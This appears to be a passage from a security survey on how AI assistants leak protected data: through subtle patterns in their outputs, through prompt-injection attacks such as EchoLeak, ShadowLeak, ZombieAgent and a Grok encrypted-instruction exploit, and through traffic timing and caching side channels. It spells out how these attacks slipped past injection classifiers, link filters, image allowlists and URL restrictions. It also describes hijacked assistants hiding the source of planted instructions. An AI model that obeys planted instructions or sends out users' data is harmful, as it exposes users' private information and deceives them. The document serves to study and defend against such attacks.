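| 4 | 0.01% | 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 41% of individual digits for Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Every two-digit number in the test had also appeared in training, but a real adversary could practise on all 100 of them too, which makes this less of a problem. Almost none of the four-digit numbers overlapped.

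Reaching the 82% took more effort. The adversary asked for 100 random four-digit numbers, guessed the secret's first digit from the list, then asked for 100 numbers starting with that digit, and continued this way to the last digit. Training the decoders for this method took 50,000 secrets and about $5,000 in model usage. With fixed requests and 1,000 secrets, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 44%.

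According to the paper, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano stayed at chance for secrets of four or more digits. But in its breakdown by digit position, the decoders got the first digit of an eight-digit secret right more than 30% of the time for Grok 4.1 Fast and every other model except GPT-5.4 nano.

The models leaked by far the most when asked for lists of numbers. Two-digit secrets had no detectable effect on open-ended writing, but single-digit secrets did. In a test with 178 requests from real users, Fairoze and colleagues removed every digit from the replies before trying to work out the secret, so they couldn't simply read it in the text. A decoder that used a numerical summary of each reply's meaning was still right 61% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.4, a decoder based on reply length was right 41% of the time.

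### Does a model leak a secret by avoiding it?

Fairoze and colleagues' explanation is that a model gives away the protected value by steering clear of it. Suppose the secret is 47. In a list of 1,000 random two-digit numbers, any particular number has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being absent. If 47 never appears, it is almost certainly the secret. The researchers call this avoidance suppression, and measure it as

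suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret) / (how often it would by chance)

A score of 1 means the model never writes the secret, and 0 means it writes it as often as chance predicts. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between suppression and leakage was 0.95.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes mainly from the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among three leaky models alone, it fell to 0.50, but three data points are too few to support a conclusion. GPT-5.4 avoided its secret more than Claude Opus 4.6 did, and leaked less.

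Another experiment is stronger evidence for the explanation. The researchers put several numbers of the same length in the prompt and told the model to protect only one. The decoders could recover the protected number from the leaky models, but did no better than chance on the other numbers. So the leak depends on the instruction to protect a number as well as on the number's presence in the prompt.

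However, avoiding one exact number can't explain the four-digit results. A list of 100 random four-digit numbers has only a 1% chance of containing any particular one, so an adversary learns almost nothing from its absence. The model must be changing something broader, perhaps how often it starts a number with the same digit as the secret.

Models told to keep a word secret also avoid using it, but their writing can still hint at it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared, but when it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A second model, given two stories and one secret word, matched the word to the right story up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

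When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid everything associated with the secret word, the second model usually picked the wrong story. An adversary can reverse those answers, so they are just as useful as correct ones. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but it set the story whose secret word was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room.

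Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found both effects at once. They told a Llama model not to mention a concept while it described a related scene, and it never did. Without the instruction, it named the concept in 10% of matched texts. At that rate, 29 texts in a row would omit the concept by chance less than 5% of the time. Yet the texts written under the instruction were slightly closer in meaning to the concept than the matched ones.

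Avoidance does not fully explain the leak, because removing the secrecy instruction made the leak worse for most models in Holtzman and West's experiment. Four of the five main models gave away the word in 97% to 100% of comparisons when the prompt stated it without asking for secrecy. Asking for secrecy lowered this by 20 to 27 percentage points for three of them. Fairoze and colleagues report the opposite for numbers. With Claude Opus 4.6, their decoder got 64% of digits right under a long, formal secrecy policy and only 5% under a one-line request to keep the number private. But they had trained the decoder on replies under a third instruction, so it could have missed a leak that took a different form.

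### Personal memories

An assistant's saved memories of its user can also affect its replies in ways a reader wouldn't notice. Fairoze and colleagues tested this with CIMemories, a benchmark that pairs invented user profiles with tasks such as applying for a bank loan or emailing a landlord (*Privacy Collapse*, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 memories in one profile. A decoder then had to judge from each reply whether a particular memory had been in the prompt.

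The score was the share of present memories flagged minus the share of absent ones flagged. The decoder scored 0.319, while a language model that only looked for the memory in the text scored 0.058.

The decoder achieved this by flagging 64% of the memories that were present and about 32% of those that weren't. At the text-reading model's false-positive rate of 2.4%, the decoder caught 14% of the memories, while the text-reading model caught 8%. In the paper's example, an email about productivity at work mentions four days of leave for a court case, and both methods caught this. Only the decoder also detected a memory of reading two books about adoption, but with so many false alarms, one correct detection could be luck.

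The result shows that a check for quoted or paraphrased secrets misses some leaks. It is weaker evidence of danger to users, because the adversary has to know which memory to look for and learns only whether the assistant had it.

### Finding a PIN with the model's own weights

An adversary who has the model's weights can guess a secret from its outputs without training a decoder. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, an open model, and told it not to reveal the PIN. They asked it for lists of ten random even numbers, then put candidate PINs into the same prompt and calculated how likely the model was to write those lists with each one. Their guess was the PIN that made the lists most likely.

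They first discarded any list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. From about 20 of the remaining lists, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, each out of 10,000 possibilities. For 36 of the 50, the right PIN was among their top five guesses. The method did much worse on two other open models, identifying one of six PINs on one model and none of six on the other.

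Outsiders may not always need a commercial assistant's weights, which they don't have, to infer what is in its context. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports up to 80% success against models that handle images and text, using harmless queries and a weaker model in place of the target.

Qwen's behaviour doesn't fit the suppression explanation well. Before the filtering, about 2% of its lists contained the PIN, which is more than chance would produce. A list of ten random even numbers below 10,000 should contain a particular even number only 0.2% of the time, and an odd one never. Stricter secrecy instructions also reduced the leak. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to identify which of five prompts had produced a single list, where four prompts contained different PINs and one had no password. They succeeded 79% of the time under the usual instruction and 44% when the prompt included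 a warning of an audit for leaks, still well above the 20% expected from guessing.

As a remedy, they added random noise to the model's scores for the 22 tokens it uses to write numbers. They used the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles (higher is worse) to measure how much the noise harmed its performance.

| Noise (standard deviation) | PINs identified | Perplexity, noise on number tokens | Perplexity, noise on all tokens |
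|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 8.30 | 8.30 |
| 2 | 1 of 6 | 8.80 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 10.27 | 252 |

Restricting the noise to number tokens clearly does less damage, but the evidence that it protects the PIN is weak. With six PINs, a fall from four to one could easily be due to chance. The runs without noise also stored the weights at higher precision than the runs with it, and Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't show that the remedy works. Average perplexity on Wikipedia is also a poor measure of the harm to someone who uses an assistant for accounting, where one wrong digit matters.

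### Why an auditor needs a sound assistant to compare

The conditions in these experiments favour the adversary. For each model and length of secret, Fairoze and colleagues report the request, number of replies and decoder that worked best. Their adversary must know how long the secret is, and the system prompt must name the value to protect. A general instruction to be discreet gives the decoder nothing to read. (They also made assistants encode a protected number by planting instructions in a message, but that is a hijacking and not an accidental leak.)

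These limits are somewhat reassuring for users, but an auditor who plants secrets meets all the conditions, because the auditor chooses the secret, knows its length, writes the instruction to protect it and can try many requests. An uncompromised assistant is therefore likely to leak more in an audit than in ordinary use.

Suppose 1 assistant in 1,000 is compromised, and a compromised one gives away a planted four-digit number in 97% of tests. If uncompromised assistants gave it away only by chance, one test in which an assistant gave away the number would raise the probability that it was compromised from 0.1% to about 91%. If they give it away 82% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, the same result raises the probability to only 0.12%.

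An auditor needs no second model to establish that a leak exists. *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* (Flemings, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) recommends comparing a model's outputs with and without the secret in its prompt. If the model still gives John Doe's address after the auditor removes it from the prompt, the model must have learned the address in training. Choosing the secret at random also helps. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) shows that a random secret that had no influence on a model will rank among the model's top k out of M candidates with probability at most k/M. A random four-digit number would therefore rank first with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

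Neither check can show that the assistant is compromised, because a sound one could fail both. Zhang and colleagues describe the same gap in copyright disputes. A writer who accuses a company of training on a book can't give the accusation's false-positive rate without knowing how the model would have behaved if the book had been left out. An auditor likewise needs an uncompromised version of the suspect assistant, and the finding that matters is the excess:

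excess = (share of secrets recovered from the suspect) − (share recovered from the control)

To tell 97% from 82%, with both kinds of error at 1%, the auditor would need to plant about 170 secrets in each assistant.

The control has to closely match the assistant being tested. GPT-5.4 nano would be a bad control for Claude Opus 4.6 because they differ enormously in how much they naturally leak. Anwar and colleagues similarly note that written reasoning varies so much between models and training methods that a normal sample from one may not show what is normal for another. The control should also have had similar harmless training, because *Privacy Collapse* found that training a model to be more helpful can make it share private details where they don't belong.

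The auditor also needs to train a separate decoder for each assistant, with the same amount of data. A decoder often works worse on a model it wasn't trained on. If the auditor trained a decoder on the suspect and reused it on the control, the control would seem to leak less even if both were sound.

The choice of task can make it easier to tell a compromised assistant from a working one. Some tasks leak nothing because the answers hardly vary. When Holtzman and West asked for a short joke, Claude Opus 4.6 told the same one about atoms for 11 of 15 secret words. But a model trained to hide secrets in its answers would also have little room to do so in such a task. Emails and summaries are better tests because they leave plenty of room for a hidden message. Working models may also leak less in them, since two-digit secrets had no detectable effect on open-ended writing in Fairoze and colleagues'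 experiment. An assistant that repeatedly gave away a whole password through emails or summaries would be much more suspicious than one that gave away a PIN through lists of random numbers.

A customer of a commercial assistant can use a fresh account with the same provider as the nearest substitute for a control. But a leak trained into the weights would affect both accounts equally, so the customer's own account would show no more leaks than the fresh one.

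## Assistants hijacked into sending data out through links and tools

In the experiments with planted PINs, an attacker had to work out the secret from the assistant's replies. An attacker who can get an assistant to open a web address doesn't need the replies, because the address can contain the secret.

### How reading an email can lead to a leak

A language model receives its operator's instructions, its user's request and any documents it looks up as one long text, and it can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from others in that text. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and an assistant that reads them may follow them. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model, which still works normally for users whose conversations don't include the planted text.

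Willison (2025), commenting on the EchoLeak attack described below, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. An assistant that reads email already has the first two, since anyone can email its user.

A hijacked assistant often sends data out through a web address. When a computer requests a page or an image, it sends the address to the host server, whose owner can log it. An address can contain almost any text, so an attacker who runs a server only needs the assistant to request an address there that includes the secret, even if no such page exists. Images are especially useful because a chat window usually loads them automatically, while a link does nothing until someone clicks it. Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if it requires no click by the victim.

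### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack got past each of Microsoft's defences.

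A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, so the researchers worded the instructions in their email as if they were for the employee and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from an approved list of sites, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. Copilot also normally named its sources, so the email included an instruction never to mention the email, for compliance reasons.

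Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that the employee would have seen an ordinary answer with, at most, a broken image. The employee's browser sent the request to the Teams service, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found related problems in May and finished the repair that month on its own servers. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim co-founder Adir Gruss said the five months Microsoft took was very long for a flaw like this. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said in its advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw. Microsoft was best placed to check this, so most customers have to rely on its statement.

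### ShadowLeak and its successor in ChatGPT

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that carries out long research tasks and can read a user's Gmail inbox. The security company Radware found that an email could contain instructions that made Deep Research send inbox data to an attacker. The instructions were in tiny or white-on-white text, which the user would overlook but the software would read. Radware reported the flaw, which it named ShadowLeak, on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) by ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team.

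The attack began when a user asked ChatGPT to summarize their emails or do research that drew on them. OODA Loop's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* explains that the request to the attacker's server came from OpenAI's cloud, so the user's device never contacted the attacker.

OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them. Briefly's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes how this stopped ShadowLeak, which relied on adding the stolen data to an address. In January, Radware (2026) announced a way around the restriction, called ZombieAgent. The attacker supplied a ready-made address for each character, and ChatGPT opened the addresses, without altering them, in the order that spelled out the secret.

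This resembles hiding a message in a choice of words. If there are 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each request carries log₂(36), or about 5.2 bits, and a 16-character password takes 16 requests. The fix made the theft slower and more conspicuous by turning one request into many to the same site, though only OpenAI and the attacker were in a position to notice.

Radware also planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. eWeek's *A 'Zombie' AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* explains that ChatGPT consulted these instructions at the start of each new conversation and kept leaking data without another email. OpenAI responded by restricting the agent from opening links from emails, with some exceptions, according to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*.

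It is doubtful that ZombieAgent harmed anyone before the patch. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the patch to December 2025 and states that thefts had already occurred, but it is an AI-written summary. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) describes the attacks as demonstrations by Radware's researchers.

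### The August 2026 disclosures

On 18 August 2026 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Copilot Personal, its consumer assistant, that the security company Varonis had reported the previous December. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link to the real Copilot website that carried an attacker's request. If a victim clicked it, Copilot ran the request at once, searched any connected email, calendar or files, and opened a web address containing what it had found. In one test, Copilot retrieved a password from an inbox.

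The researchers found the flaw by asking Copilot why such a link couldn't work. Copilot gave a technical reason each time it refused, and one of those reasons included an undocumented setting that made the link work.

A victim would have seen a Copilot page open with a request they hadn't typed. Closing the tab didn't stop the theft, because Copilot, not the browser, fetched the address. Varonis's claim that there were no anomalous signals is true only of the outgoing request. The attacker's instructions were part of the link, so the message that delivered it and the victim's browser history would normally contain a copy of them.

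Varonis also showed that Copilot could summarise a web page normally while saving instructions from the page in its permanent memory. In one example, the planted memory was that a known software flaw posed no risk. Someone who later asked Copilot about the flaw could get bad security advice with no sign of where it came from. They could find the entry in Copilot's memory settings, but Varonis notes that users rarely look there.

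Microsoft rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. This is only mildly reassuring, because the requests left from Microsoft's side, so Varonis would have had little chance of seeing a real theft.

Two days after that repair, the security company Adversa AI published *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), which describes an attack on Grok that xAI had not fixed. The attack uses a web page containing encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them, so a filter that only reads text can't detect their meaning. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Grok decrypted the instructions with its own code tool and trusted the result because it came from a program Grok had run. It then opened web addresses containing the user's name,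 approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt from the conversation.

Grok showed no warning and didn't ask for permission. But the reasoning steps it displayed included the addresses it opened, which contained the user's data. This theft was therefore visible in the outputs, and someone who read the steps could have caught it, as users had caught Grok's searches for Musk's opinions a year earlier. A casual reader might still have missed it because the attackers had labelled the stolen data a "decryption key".

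Adversa told xAI about the attack on 3 June and tried again on 4 and 10 August. xAI acknowledged the first report but gave no date for a fix, and the attack still worked on 19 August. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, didn't respond to questions, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. Adversa demonstrated the theft on a test conversation and reports no real victims. This attack is less well corroborated than the others, which the vendors confirmed by fixing the flaws. Adversa also sells a product that it says blocks the attack.

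### An email tool that copied its messages

Researchers staged all of those thefts, but the developer of postmark-mcp was actually taking users' email. The free plug-in blind-copied every message an assistant sent through it. The assistant worked normally, and only the plug-in was malicious.

The plug-in was a copy of a genuine project of the same name, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025, two days after the first upload and about eight days before Koi published its findings. That left little time for a run of clean versions to earn users' trust, as Koi's account suggests they had.

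Koi's figure of 1,500 downloads a week is compatible with the total of 1,643 because the package had existed for only ten days. The number of stolen emails is much less certain. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day, but Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* gives the same range without "a day" and adds that the true number may have been smaller. If that range is the total for the eight days, it is one-eighth of what Koi's daily estimate implies.

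After Koi's scanner flagged the package, Koi contacted the developer, who deleted it from the public site. This didn't remove copies already installed, so Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025), an advisory from 26 September, told users to uninstall it, replace any passwords they had sent through it and search their email logs for the blind copies.

### Why it matters where the data leaves

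| Attack | Where the data left | Who could have recorded it leaving |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The user's browser, then a Microsoft server | The user's company, in part, and Microsoft |
| ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI |
| Copilot Personal | Microsoft's servers | Microsoft |
| Grok | xAI's browsing tool | xAI, and a user who saved the displayed steps |
| postmark-mcp | The company's own email service | The company and the email service |

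Security software on a company's network can log where requests from an employee's laptop go and sometimes block them, but requests from OpenAI's servers don't cross that network. KBI.Media's *Radware Reveals ZombieAgent Zero-Click Vulnerability Enabling Silent AI Agent Takeover* (2026) explains that an attack carried out from those servers leaves no logs on the employee's device and sends no traffic through the company's firewalls. The company sees an employee using ChatGPT whether or not ChatGPT is also communicating with an attacker.

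A request from the user's device can still be hard to recognise as theft. In EchoLeak, the company would have seen a browser contact Microsoft Teams, which its browsers did routinely. To discover the theft, it would have had to decrypt the traffic and notice private data in the full URL.

Grok has leaked data both through the user's device and through its own web requests. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes a 2024 attack in which the user's device loaded an image from the attacker's server. This revealed the user's IP address to the attacker, but someone watching the user's network could have seen the connection. xAI closed that report, saying the flaw had no practical impact. In the 2026 attack, Grok opened the addresses itself, so the user's network would have had no connection to the attacker to record.

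Companies may have more success looking for signs of an attack in the assistant's inputs than in its outputs. The ShadowLeak email stayed in the victim's inbox, so a search for invisible text might have found it even though the company couldn't see the outgoing request. A malicious web page leaves less evidence because its owner can change it after the assistant has read it.

An auditor can avoid the problem by using their own server as the destination. The auditor puts a random fake password in a test account, sends the account an email with harmless planted instructions, and checks whether the password arrives at the server. This works wherever the request is sent from, and a match would be hard to explain as chance. However, the test only shows that an assistant is vulnerable to the instructions the auditor tried, not whether someone else has already hijacked a particular user's assistant.

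### Why repairs have led to new variants

Blocking outside images in the chat window would have stopped the zero-click version of EchoLeak, but it doesn't stop leaks from an assistant that fetches addresses from the provider's servers. The assistant's output may also appear in another program. In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (May 2026) reported that a Microsoft agent could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain outside images, which leaked data when the user opened the message.

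A list of approved sites is only as safe as the least secure service on it. An attack got around this defence through Microsoft Teams in 2025, and another, called SearchLeak, did so through Bing, TechRadar reported in June 2026. Microsoft fixed both flaws. In January it had also fixed a Copilot flaw that let an attacker keep taking data after the victim closed the chat, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026).

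Each of these repairs blocks one route for data to leave, but the model remains as likely as before to follow a stranger's instructions. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) compares them to putting a guardrail on a dangerous bend instead of banking the road. New features such as memory, code tools and the ability to send email also add new routes. Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, cites experts' warnings that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

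Some defences still work. Adversa tried the same encryption trick on Google's Gemini and got it to produce forbidden content, but couldn't steal data because Gemini's code tool couldn't reach outside websites. Blocking that access was more reliable here than trying to recognise every malicious request.

Reddy and Gujral suggest marking text from outside the company and telling the model not to obey it. This may help, but it still depends on the model following the right instructions. Adversa proposes a stricter separation: a model with no tools or passwords reads the untrusted page and returns only structured data, such as a date or a price, to the model that can act. An assistant built this way would be less useful for open-ended jobs, since a free-form summary could carry the attacker's instructions.

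Adversa also recommends asking the user before an assistant contacts a new site, and showing the full address with the data filled in. The user would then see the outgoing request wherever it was sent from. This would work best against an attack like the one on Grok, where the user could see their own name and prompts in the address. In ZombieAgent, each address stood for a single character, so a user who approved them one by one might not realise that together they spelled a password.

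## What the timing and size of a reply reveal

A hijacked assistant sends data to an attacker's server. An uncompromised assistant running on uncompromised machines can also accidentally reveal the topic of a conversation to anyone who can watch its encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi. The user sees the same reply whether or not anyone is watching.

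### Why a streamed reply has a rhythm

A language model processes the whole prompt and then writes its reply one token at a time. Most chat products stream the reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes the time per token as relatively constant, but it differs between models and machines. Some services speed up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and keeping the correct guesses, so predictable text arrives in faster bursts.

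In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used variations in packet timing to tell two prompts apart. Their attacker sends each prompt to the model many times, records the intervals between packets, and then judges from a victim's traffic which prompt the victim sent.

Encryption hides the words in a packet, but not when the packet arrives or how big it is:

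size of encrypted packet = size of its contents + a constant

If each packet holds one token, a watcher can subtract the constant overhead from the packet's size to get the token's length. An attack published in 2024 did this, then used a language model to write sentences whose tokens had the right lengths. It accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's replies and inferred the topic of 53%.

### Whisper Leak: recognising a topic

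Some companies send tokens in groups, which hides the length of each one. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether a watcher could still recognise a sensitive topic from the pattern of packets, using 28 models from the major providers. For the sensitive topic, they wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times. For background traffic, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each.

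They then trained three types of classifier on the packet sizes and intervals: a set of decision trees, a neural network for sequences, and a small language model adapted to read packet data. They tested these on 20 versions of the question that weren't in the training data. The scores below measure how well a classifier finds the sensitive conversations without flagging others. A perfect classifier scores 100% and guessing scores about 50%.

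| Model | Best score, sizes only | Best score, timing only | Best score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

For 17 of the 28 models, the best score was above 97%. Sizes usually revealed much more than timing, except where the provider sent many tokens at once, as Google did.

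Real traffic contains far fewer conversations about money laundering than this test did, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a network with 10,000 other conversations for every sensitive one. They estimated that, for the same 17 models, a watcher could catch a fifth of the sensitive conversations with no false alarms.

That projection rests on little data, since the published figures imply that each test included only about 2,340 background conversations. When the watcher tries to catch half the sensitive conversations, a single false alarm cuts the projected share of correct flags from 100% to 10.5%, as it does for four models. Even with no false alarms in 2,340 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 13 in 10,000. A watcher who caught a fifth of the sensitive conversations would then be right about only 1.5% of the people flagged. McDonald and Bar Or advise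 a conservative reading. Still, the result held for 17 models, the classifiers improved with more training data, and a watcher who sees the same person flagged repeatedly can be more confident.

They also tested three defences. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Defence | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random padding to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
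| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injecting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk of leaking information through timing and size for most of the models tested. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time and were still among the 17 most exposed. Another defense, injecting fake packets, doubled or tripled the traffic.

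### NetEcho: reconstructing a conversation

*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025), which appeared a month before *Whisper Leak*, describes an attack meant to recover whole conversations, including the user's prompt. The attacker knows which application the victim uses and has an account on it. The attacker holds 5,000 to 10,000 conversations on the same subject and records the traffic from each. When the victim's traffic arrives, the attacker finds the most similar recordings and gives them as examples to a language model, which writes a reply with tokens of the observed lengths. A second model guesses the prompt. The attacker sends the guess to the real application, checks how closely the new traffic matches the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

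The paper reports recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation, for about $55 in fees across 1,200 victims. The 70% combines several measures of similarity, so it doesn't mean the attacker could read 70% of the words. An attack counted as successful if the average similarity was at least 50%, and 95% of attacks met that threshold.

In the medical test, some of this similarity existed before the attack because all the prompts followed a similar questionnaire. The attacker's own examples already scored 0.943 out of 1 for closeness in meaning to the victims' prompts, and after the attack the scores were between 0.937 and 0.962. The test on legal clauses is better evidence because the starting examples matched the victims' replies at only 0.416, measured letter by letter.

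| Service | Letter-by-letter match after the attack |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek's interface for developers | 0.707 |
| GPT-4o's interface for developers | 0.493 |
| A chatbot built on a GPT model | 0.857 |

The last two rows show how an application can undo its provider's protection. OpenAI's interface sent tokens in groups, which made the attack much less accurate, but the chatbot built on it split the groups and sent users one token at a time.

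### How well the protections hold

The internet company Cloudflare began adding random padding after the 2024 attack. McDonald and Bar Or warned providers about their own attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Several other providers declined to act or never replied.

Almost all the *Whisper Leak* results predate these fixes. The exception is the padding test, which used Microsoft's live service with padding switched on and off. McDonald and Bar Or think a score of 92.9% is probably too low for a practical attack with current methods, though better methods could change that.

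Zhang and colleagues sorted applications into seven types and found full protection in only one, the big companies' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which both group and pad their tokens. Padding hides only sizes. A watcher who could see only how many tokens arrived together still picked the right topic out of ten for 54% to 73% of conversations with DeepSeek. For GPT-4o the figure was about 11%, barely better than guessing.

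More recent work confirms that traffic from unprotected services still reveals information about users' prompts. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used only the traffic from the model to the user to sort prompts into six categories, such as coding or summarising, with 67% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. They ran open models on their own server, so their result doesn't test the companies' fixes.

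### What a shared cache gives away

The wait before the first token can also leak information. Many services cache the results of processing recent prompts. If a new prompt begins with the same words as a cached one, the model can skip processing those words and start its reply sooner. When customers share a cache, one of them can send a guessed prompt and learn from a fast reply that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

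In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in autumn 2024 for prompt caches shared between accounts. They sent a long string of random letters from one account, then sent a string with the same first 95% from another account and timed the response. They compared 250 of these timings with 250 for entirely new strings, collecting both kinds in random order. They reported a cache only if chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

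The researchers found caches at eight providers, and at seven of them at least one model's cache was open to every customer. At least five providers made changes after hearing the results. The test missed DeepSeek's cache because the researchers could find no difference in timing, even though the service reported when it had reused a stored prompt.

Checking whether someone sent a known text is easier than recovering an unknown one. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) recovered a hidden system prompt token by token, using an average of 111 queries per token. Gu and colleagues couldn't do this on commercial services, because a single wrong token ruins every later guess and the attacker's own queries end up in the cache.

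A provider can give each customer a separate cache, but then loses some of the savings. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes a defense in which the provider keeps the shared cache and watches for someone trying many different continuations of the same text. When it detects this, it delays the replies so that they seem to come from an empty cache. With this defense, three published attacks did little better than guessing. *Where the Savings Go* (2026), a study of the limits of hiding cache hits, found that an attacker could detect a stored secret of 4,096 tokens without error while the server received up to 80 other small requests a second. That result comes from at most 25 trials per condition.

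### Can an auditor use delay as evidence?

Gu and colleagues used response delays to discover something that providers hadn't told their customers. An auditor might hope to use the same method to detect a substituted model or traffic routed through someone else's machine.

Some evidence suggests that models have recognisable rhythms. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on traffic from ten commercial models and tested it under new conditions. Its score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications, was about 85% on a different day, 74% from a different country and 70% through a virtual private network routed via Germany. Pouryousef and colleagues identified ten open models with 97.7% accuracy, but relied heavily on packet sizes. In a smaller test, accuracy was 66.5% using timing alone, compared with 95.7% using all the measurements. Rewording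 the prompts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

These scores are too low to justify accusing a provider based on one reply. Both classifiers also choose from a fixed list of models, so they would mislabel a substitute that isn't on it. Token timing depends on the hardware too. Alhazbi and colleagues found that models ran about ten times slower on an ordinary processor than on a graphics chip, so an auditor could mistake a hardware upgrade for a new model. And a provider that secretly switched to a smaller, faster model could delay its tokens to imitate the original. The auditor can at least compare the text as well, as Wu and colleagues did with relays.

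A detour delays the whole reply, but if the relay passes on each packet promptly, the gaps between tokens stay the same. The auditor therefore has to rely on the wait for the first token, which gives only one measurement per reply. The test through Germany comes closest to a published measurement. It shows that a detour changes the traffic enough to confuse a classifier, but Alhazbi and colleagues weren't trying to detect the detour. A server that copies a conversation after sending the reply adds no delay.

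Timing is more promising if the compromise slows down every token. Suppose a server inspects each token before sending it, which adds an average of 2 milliseconds (ms) to each gap. The gaps also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 10 ms, and each varies independently of the others. The auditor knows the normal average and flags the server if the measured average is more than 1 ms above it. To keep both false alarms and misses to 5%, the auditor needs

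n = ((1.645 + 1.645) × 10 / 2)² ≈ 270 gaps

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of a bell curve in one tail. If each token has its own packet, one reply of average length is enough.

Alhazbi and colleagues measured standard deviations of 5 to 9 ms on a local network, close to the example, but 100 to 306 ms over the internet between Qatar and Sweden. At 100 ms, the auditor would need about 27,000 gaps.

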